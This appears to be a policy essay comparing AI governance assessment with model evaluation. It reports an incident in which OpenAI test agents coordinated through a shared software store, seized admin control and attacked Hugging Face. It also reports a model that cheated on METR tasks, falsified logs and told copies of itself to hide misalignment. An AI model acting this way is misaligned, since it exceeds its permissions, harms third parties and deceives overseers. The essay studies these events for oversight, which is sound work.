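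An earlier version of the study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on injuries at individual workplaces. The researchers could then compare certified workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industry.

Injuries and illnesses fell by 20% at certified workplaces relative to the matched group, and the result held for both minor and severe injuries, according to BSI, which sells certification. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, notes in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* that organisations that were already safer were also more likely to seek a certificate. Both companies have a commercial reason to publicise good news about certificates, though the researchers do not work for either.

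The study therefore found that careful companies chose to get certified, which is a selection effect, and that certified companies then became safer, which looks like a real effect of the standard. Ignoring the selection effect would overstate the benefit of certification. Suppose an ordinary plant has 5 injuries a year for every 100 workers, while plants about to seek a certificate have 4, and their rate drops to 3.2 after certification. Comparing them with the ordinary plant would credit the certificate with a 36% reduction, but comparing them with uncertified plants that also started at 4 and stayed there would put the reduction at 20%.

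A customer who only wants a safe supplier can choose the certified plant, because it is safer whatever the reason. But a government that plans to make the standard compulsory should expect a reduction of 20% at most, because forcing a careless company to get a certificate will not turn it into the kind of company that would have volunteered. The reduction may be smaller if reluctant managers do the minimum.

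The same applies to governance scores for AI companies. A high score might identify a careful company even if its committees never changed a decision. But if high-scoring companies behave more safely only because careful companies are more likely to set up committees, requiring every other company to set up the same committees would not make their conduct safer.

### Why one standard went with safer conduct and the other did not

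Outside checks are the most obvious explanation. A company could belong to Responsible Care based on its own report, but it needed an outside party's approval to get an OHSAS certificate. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says clear and impartial evaluation is one feature that successful programmes share. He also thinks they need outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation.

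After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one detailed study judged highly successful. King and Lenox point out that the institute could take its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The companies may also have had different motives. When a worker is injured, the employer loses money and working time, so a procedure that prevents injuries can partly pay for itself, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Chemical firms set up Responsible Care to repair their industry's reputation, and a firm could benefit from that without doing its share of the work.

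A third possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. Injuries are common enough for managers to see within a year or two whether a new procedure works. Emissions tend to change in jumps, when a company replaces its equipment, so improvements in management could take longer to appear in the figures. We can't tell from either study which explanation is right.

On most of these points, AI developers in 2026 look more like the chemical firms. They set their own thresholds, usually assess their own compliance, and could cause harm that falls mainly on other people. Illinois' yearly audits should bring them closer to the OHSAS model. But even a well-audited developer will have trouble learning from experience the way a factory does, because the disasters its framework is supposed to prevent are rare or have never happened.

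### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

There are some outcomes to examine at AI companies. In early July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first among nine companies for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They ran on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

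OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, but its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The following dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through a shared software store, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July |
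| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began blocking the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
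| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led to evidence against OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI had long used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but monitoring failed in this case because the company had concentrated on the agents that help its staff write code, not on research and testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after learning exactly what they had missed, so this probably overstates how well they would catch something new.

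The response also failed. On 27 June the alert worked and responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but someone then decided that the behaviour was tolerable. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can pause the work. This suggests that on-call staff did not have clear rules on any of these points in June.

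On 5 July responders acted quickly, but they treated the problem as a fault in the software store and repaired it. The leaders of incident response did not understand that agents had been using it to cooperate. The day after testing resumed, agents found another way to cooperate.

Oversight should have mattered most in the decision to resume testing, which was a go/no-go decision whether or not anyone at OpenAI called it that. An assessor would want to know who approved it and whether that person had heard about the message board. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and the repairs. It would be more useful to know whether either body heard about the June alert before the attack.

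Governance explains only part of what happened. The agents used an unreported software flaw that no risk committee would have found. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI regards the episode as a failure of alignment as much as of security, because the models chose to act without permission. Even a perfect escalation procedure would only have brought the warning to a senior manager, who might also have decided to carry on. Still, OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

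### What the outside investigators could not check

Most of what we know about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research were tasked with explaining how the agents behaved, and their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR did not see the company's report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from its last week. The investigators could therefore say little about why staff let the test continue in June, and nothing about the week when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents had done.

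Within their scope, they had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. In roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, they found that agents had falsified small parts. This is a problem for auditors as well as for OpenAI's monitors, because auditors often rely on logs to check what people tell them.

OpenAI's account is more believable where it is embarrassing. A company that wanted to look good would not have volunteered that its on-call staff found the message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. But readers cannot tell how much it left out. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

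### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The company and the state agree on many of the basic facts, but Bonta explains them more harshly. He called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

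The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

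Bonta is relying on two general laws, not on SB 53's rules for safety frameworks. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which the state says include both the misleading assurances and the unauthorised access to other people's systems. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

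According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the return of any improper profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. It says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, the penalties could reach $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

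OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state says OpenAI has been less open than this suggests and has not answered the state's detailed questions.

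The claim about culture will be hard to prove from the facts already in public. A company that cared mainly about speed might have let the June test continue, but so might a careful company whose on-call engineer had never seen agents cooperate and did not realise what it meant. To tell which explanation is right, the state would need to know how staff discussed the decision, whether anyone asked for a delay, and what managers said to them. If OpenAI does not settle first and the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, state lawyers could demand internal messages and question employees under oath. They would then have better access to OpenAI's decision-making than any of its invited assessors.

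### Was the scorecard wrong about OpenAI?

The attack shows that a company with a high score can still have a serious failure of oversight. It is much weaker evidence on whether companies with high scores have fewer failures on average, so a rating with OpenAI at the top isn't necessarily worthless.

The sample is tiny. Suppose only three of the nine companies in the index had models capable of such an attack, and the scores had nothing to do with safety. The company ranked first for risk assessment would still have had a one in three chance of being the one responsible, so the attack is almost no evidence for or against the rating.

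Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap.

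The number of such incidents we know about is a poor way to rank companies, because it depends partly on how many each company notices. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year and notices 80% of them, while another has 200 and notices 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first will report 40 incidents and the second 20, so the second will look safer despite having four times as many. California's figure of more than 80 has this weakness because it comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and a company that had never looked for such incidents would have had none to report.

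Testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI led the risk assessment ranking partly because it ran many evaluations, and the attack happened during one of them. A developer that never tested its models' hacking ability would have avoided this accident, but it might have released a dangerous model without knowing it.

Companies with the most capable models can afford more safety staff and attract more scrutiny, so they tend to write better frameworks. Their models can also do more damage. A simple comparison might therefore show more incidents at companies with good governance, even if that governance prevents many others. King and Lenox faced a similar difficulty, so they compared each plant with others of its size and type.

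The index was not meant to forecast accidents, and its evidence predates the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue. Companies were graded on things like the range of their tests and their use of outside testers, and OpenAI may well have deserved to come first on those. Even so, many readers will take a high mark for "risk assessment" to mean that the company notices danger in time. If the mark covers how widely a company tests but not how safely it runs the tests, the institute should make that clear or add an indicator for safe testing.

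The panel's written advice was more useful than its ranking. The panel advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff used models widely. This did not predict the attack, which came from models under test, but it would have drawn a reader's attention to what happens inside the company before release.

OpenAI scored zero on internal audit in the SaferAI rating, but so did six of the other eleven companies, so the missing audit team can't explain why the attack came from OpenAI. Treating that score as a warning would also be hindsight, because anyone who searches 65 criteria after an accident will find one that seems to have predicted it.

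### What data would make a fair test?

A score's predictive validity is its ability to forecast later results. To measure it for governance scores, researchers would have to fix the scores first and then count incidents over the next year or two, using the same definition of an incident for every company. They would also need to count near misses, such as the agents' takeover of the software store, which began on 26 June and which staff discovered on 5 July. The takeover is not known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

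There are too few serious incidents to show whether well-governed companies have fewer of them. Suppose they have half as many as badly governed companies, and both groups run their agents for the same number of hours. Researchers would need about 70 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and they should not wait for 70 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. There may already be enough smaller incidents, judging by METR's 44 and OpenAI's 80, but these would help only if companies with fewer smaller incidents also have fewer serious ones.

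Researchers would then need to know how much each company was exposed to risk: how many agents it ran, for how long, with which tools, and how capable the agents were. Without this information, a company that halved its testing would seem to have become safer. Developers could report it privately if they considered it a trade secret.

Researchers would also need to estimate how many incidents each company misses. An auditor could plant harmless signs of misbehaviour in a company's systems and record how many the staff catch, how long they take and whether the warning reaches someone who can stop the work. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If OpenAI and other developers ran such tests and shared the results with outsiders, researchers could adjust each company's incident count for the incidents it probably missed.

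Existing laws will not provide most of this. California's yearly incident summaries will leave out most near misses, and because the summaries are anonymous, readers won't be able to match an incident with a company's score. King and Lenox could do their study because American law made every sizeable plant publish its toxic releases under its own name. They thought such research would be almost impossible in many industries.

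METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would help explain why a model misbehaved. To test governance, they would also need the records that were out of scope in July, which show who received each warning and what they decided.

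With so few companies, the best evidence may come from comparisons inside one of them. A developer could introduce a new escalation rule in randomly chosen research teams first and add the others a few months later. An auditor who planted the same warnings in both groups could measure whether the rule made people respond faster. This would be closer to the Gujarat experiment than to a scorecard, and nobody would have to wait for a disaster. It would show whether the rule works in ordinary conditions at that company, but not whether managers would still follow it when a warning threatened an important launch.

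## Can governance assessment replace model evaluation?

An experiment of that kind could show that a company acts on every planted warning within the hour, but not whether any of its models is dangerous. Somebody has to test a model before there can be a real warning about it, so governance assessment can't replace model evaluation. But in 2026 testers had growing trouble measuring the most capable models, and they began to fill the gaps with what they knew about the companies.

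### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| | Model evaluation | Governance assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | One version of a model can or cannot do something, or tends to do it, under the test conditions | A company made its decisions in a certain way in the cases the assessors examined |
| What puts it out of date | New weights, tools or filters, or more computing time per answer | A new policy, a new manager, or a launch that matters more than the last one |
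| Who can game it | The developer and the model | Mainly the developer |
| Cost | Hours for a single jailbreak, months for a broad study | Little for reading published policies, millions of dollars for years of close access |
| Models used only inside the company | Only if the developer gives testers access | Only if assessors can see internal records |

A good test lets an outsider prove a company wrong. Testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, exposed a weakness that nobody could have found by reading the company's policies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards on the model's hacking abilities.

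But the finding soon went out of date because OpenAI changed the safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word for how well it worked. To decide how far to trust that word, a reader would want to know how OpenAI checks its fixes and who can delay a launch until the checks are finished.

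Evidence about governance usually stays valid longer than model evaluations, but outsiders may not notice when it becomes outdated. Developers announce new models, but outsiders may not hear that managers have stopped listening to the risk team. Written policies can also change quickly. The advocacy group ARI claims that, in the past two years, all three leading developers have either retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI is campaigning for binding federal rules and has reason to put this strongly, but changes in policy wording at Anthropic and Google DeepMind support at least part of the claim.

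Replacing model evaluation with governance assessment might not save much expert time, because both need people who understand frontier AI. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR, which does both, has had trouble hiring despite the money it has raised, and says the number of people able to evaluate these systems independently is growing too slowly.

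### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
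| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Such attempts are hard to score because breaking into a marking system takes skill that could be dangerous but isn't what the task was meant to measure.

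METR also has few long tasks, so decisions about a handful of attempts can change the estimate a lot. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. When METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to reach a rough judgement, but it means the independent evaluator relied partly on the company's measurements when its own test failed.

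Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks mislead in the opposite direction, by making models look better at real work than they are. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out messier ones. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in actual use. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

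If Naam is right, people who forecast automated research from benchmark scores should expect it later than they do now. His figures are less informative about misuse, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, while a researcher who uses AI at work needs it to succeed reliably on that day's problem.

### When a model may know it is a test

Apollo Research, which also had early access to Sol, found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, in which case its behaviour in them is a better guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Or it may recognise them just as well but no longer write this down, in which case testers have lost a warning sign. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial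 awareness of its situation, so the first explanation is hard to accept without more evidence.

Sol's misbehaviour included cheating and hiding what it had done. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, because this suggested that it would notice worse ones. METR credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, for monitoring models that its staff were using, and for telling METR about incidents.

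By the same reasoning, METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR says outsiders can't use the usual pre-release tests to determine whether a model has learned to avoid detection, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

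Suppose two companies each have a model that shows no deception in any test. One company never penalised its model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, while the other did so thousands of times. The first company's result is much better evidence of safety. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor would have to examine how each company trained its model and how it decided to train it that way.

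Evidence about a company can mislead an evaluator too. On 26 June, METR praised OpenAI's monitoring of its internal deployments. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, which the company had monitored less closely than its coding agents. METR may have been right about internal deployments, but a reader who applied its praise to all of OpenAI's monitoring would have been too confident.

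### Models that outsiders have not seen

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Outside testers cannot ask for access to a model they don't know exists.

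METR went much further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), spending about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It examined three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

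Public models alone would have been weaker evidence for this. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR also could not have established it through interviews alone. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Staff may overrate the help they get, or they may save time on work that does little to improve the next model. Either way, an assessor who relied on their estimates would have badly overstated the acceleration.

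The result is relevant to one of Anthropic's rules. Under wording it adopted in April, the company crosses a threshold for AI research when the overall rate of progress in capabilities doubles. METR's best estimate is slightly below two, but its confidence interval extends well above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic says it will publish its own analysis. A governance assessor could find out who at Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed and what must happen next, but would still need METR's estimate, which leaves room for disagreement.

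METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An assessor with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

Readers of METR's own report have a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety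 concern, but both reasons favour redaction, so readers cannot tell how much weight each one had. METR could at least tell readers which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following calculation is the author's own, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Suppose there is a 0.10 chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, tests detect the danger with probability *s*, and once they have, the company takes effective action with probability *a*. The chance that the model is dangerous and nobody deals with it is:

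Unaddressed risk = 0.10 × (1 − *s* × *a*)

| Situation | *s* | *a* | Unaddressed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Better tests | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.0525 |
| A more responsive company | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.024 |
| Perfect tests, but nobody acts | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A perfect company with no tests | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

From this starting point, better tests reduce the risk by an eighth, while a more responsive company reduces it by more than half. The company makes the larger difference only because it was the weaker part, not because governance matters more than testing in general. If tests caught half the dangerous models and the company acted on 80% of the warnings, the unaddressed risk would again be 0.06, but raising *s* to 0.95 would now reduce it to 0.024. The calculation shows that testing and governance are each worth little without the other, and that money is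 best spent on whichever is worse.

We don't know whether *a* or *s* is worse at any real company. OpenAI's staff detected some of what its agents were doing in June 2026 and let the test continue, which suggests a low *a*. Testers could not measure Sol robustly, which suggests that *s* is also low.

The formula also treats *s* and *a* as separate, although governance affects both. Managers decide which models to test, how long testers get and whether outsiders may take part. If a company never tests the models that only its staff use, *s* is zero for those models, however skilled the testers are. Poor tests can also reduce *a*. A product manager who wants to launch can dispute a result that could mean either 11 hours or 270 more easily than a working jailbreak.

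The formula also omits precautions taken before anyone has detected a danger, such as securing every large model as if it were dangerous. This omission matters more than the other for the idea of doing without tests. Suppose a company runs no tests but applies full safeguards to half of its models, chosen at random. Ten of every 100 models are dangerous, so if the safeguards work, the unaddressed risk is 0.05, lower than the 0.06 at the starting point. But the company also restricts 45 of the 90 safe models. Safeguarding all 100 would reduce the risk to zero but restrict all 90 safe ones.

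Governance can therefore stand in for testing to some extent, but a company that relies on it this way gives up a lot, and gives up more when its competitors are less careful. A company that restricted every model without evidence would come under pressure to loosen the restrictions, and it would need tests to decide which models to start with.

### The company as the right unit

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the strongest case for starting with the company. It argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

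They first argue that it is hard to decide which models a law should cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that answers better when it has more time to think about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to define, since regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

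A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Safety frameworks that rely on capability thresholds have the same weakness. If finding a dangerous ability means delaying a launch, a company can avoid the delay by testing less thoroughly. An outside evaluator can compensate by testing the model, but only someone who examines the company can find out whether its staff avoided looking for dangerous abilities.

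Some risks don't come from a model's properties. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government could use to build its own powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish a committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. Risks can also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could do serious harm.

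One argument for supervising AI developers is that frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks themselves because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Frontier AI systems can also become riskier after release, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit them.

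CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees more merit in a compute threshold. It says training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. That qualification matters because o1 was a new type. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold is also rough, and it doesn't measure whether a company's models are dangerous. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for the companies that have the most duties. This is similar to the mixed designs Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step.

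Their argument is persuasive about whom the law should cover, but it doesn't show that regulators could do without model evaluation, and they don't claim it does. Under one rule they suggest, a developer would regularly disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and which tests it had used to look for them. A company that ran no evaluations would have nothing useful to disclose. Both men also co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for auditors to examine models as well as organisations.

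Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A regulator could supervise every company that spends $1 billion a year and still miss a small one whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. They say they don't have a very good answer to this. Model evaluation has a clear advantage here, because anyone who can obtain a model can test it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model reports. Three had no involvement from the developer, and those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

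A more recent proposal in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a single self-regulatory organisation. The rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics of such bodies fear that the industry would control them or that their rules would be stifling. Whoever wrote the rules would still have to decide what developers should test for and how well.

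### Why thresholds need tests

The case for treating evaluations as indispensable is that a capability threshold has no effect until someone finds out what the model can do.

This argument holds even though some measurements are poor, because a threshold often requires only a rough answer. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes two common ways to get one. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model with an earlier one that the company judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, for example, the company can infer that it poses less biological risk. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check for capabilities that someone would need to cause a particular harm. If the model lacks an essential one, its average score hardly matters.

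Both methods have limits that testers can't remove on their own. A relative assessment carries over any mistake from the earlier decision, so an assessor should check how the company made that decision and whether anyone has reviewed it since. A bottleneck assessment is most reassuring when a model fails, and models now fail less often. Once a model has all the capabilities on the list, testers know that it could contribute to serious harm, and safety depends on its safeguards and whether the company maintains them.

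Tests are still useful as models improve. After Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, the useful question was how well its safeguards worked, and people could measure that only by trying to break them. But they could not learn this way whether someone at OpenAI would respond to a classifier alert at three in the morning.

### Combining both in a safety case

A developer uses a safety case to argue, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three typical arguments: that the model cannot cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, and that the model is unlikely to try.

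The three arguments need different mixtures of evidence. An inability argument rests mostly on capability tests. A control argument needs tests of the safeguards, plus evidence that staff keep them running and respond to alarms. An argument that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm depends on behaviour tests, but also on how the company trained the model, since training can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. As models become more capable, developers lose the inability argument first and then have to rely on the other two, which depend more on governance evidence.

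METR's recent plans reflect this. In 2025 METR (2025) said its risk assessments would draw on capability tests, extrapolation, real-world impacts and information from the companies. METR now wants the public to have more evidence on three questions:

- What do a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and could training be suppressing signs of something worse?
- Could the developer's own agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
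- How much is AI speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

Evaluators can't answer any of these by testing only a released model, or by reading only an organisation chart.

To write a safety case, a company must state which claims it is relying on, so critics know what to challenge. Listing the claims also shows how quickly doubts add up. If a case depends on four independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

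The method currently has two serious weaknesses. The first is that companies do not clearly define what level of risk is acceptable. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Without a tolerance set in advance, a company can finish its argument and then declare the remaining risk acceptable, however large it is.

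The second weakness is that the company writes the case and chooses the evidence. Outside review helps. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from automated research, it published an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change its public report in line with the update. But reviewers can help only if they see what the company left out, and METR's later finding about the August risk report shows why they need to see it.

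Ball and Ramakrishnan's problem of combinations also applies to safety cases. A company could write a sound case for the capable agent and another for the weaker model that knows about biology, yet not consider what happens if someone uses them together. To cover that risk, the company needs a safety case for its operations as a whole. An assessor would have to combine test results with evidence about who has access to what to review that case properly.

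### Is outside assessment "pseudoscience"?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has used that word to dismiss outside assessments. Eastland reports that administration officials also distrusted the groups best placed to conduct them, because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism. Supporters of this movement try to calculate how to do the most good, and generally favour slowing AI development.

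The evidence above supports a good argument for that single word, which isn't an argument by itself. METR's measurements of one model differed more than twentyfold depending on a scoring choice. METR based its conclusions about Anthropic partly on evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see. The reviewers come from a small community whose members often expect AI to be dangerous, and they gain influence if the public agrees. A sceptic could reasonably say that a field with these problems shouldn't decide which products a company may sell.

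If these complaints count against model evaluation, they count even more against governance assessment. Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and compare their scores, but there is no equivalent test for whether a chief risk officer really challenged the chief executive. Anyone who calls model evaluation pseudoscience therefore has little reason to prefer governance assessment.

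But the complaints don't apply equally to every outside finding. Whether a jailbreak works doesn't depend on what its discoverer believes about humanity's future, and OpenAI responded to the UK institute's jailbreak by changing its safeguards. METR's estimate for Sol was much weaker evidence, but METR said so itself. People who wanted to cause alarm would have led with the figure of 270 hours. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

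The sceptics' position is weakest on what should happen instead. The administration has held that AI companies are responsible for policing themselves. The public can rely on that only if it believes that the companies test their models properly and act on the results, which is a strong claim about their governance. The companies have more to lose from a bad result than outside testers do, and they use many of the same methods. If those methods are worthless, so are the companies' assurances based on them.

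A consistent sceptic can escape this by arguing that the danger was always small. If the chance of a dangerous model in the earlier illustration is 0.001 instead of 0.10, the unaddressed risk falls from 0.06 to 0.0006, and few people would do much to reduce it further. The real disagreement between many sceptics and safety researchers is probably about the size of that initial chance. Evidence about what AI can do in practice might settle it, but better auditing rules won't. Naam uses evidence of this kind, drawn from OpenAI and Google usage data, to make his case for slower progress. He complains that Anthropic has not published data of the same detail and quality.
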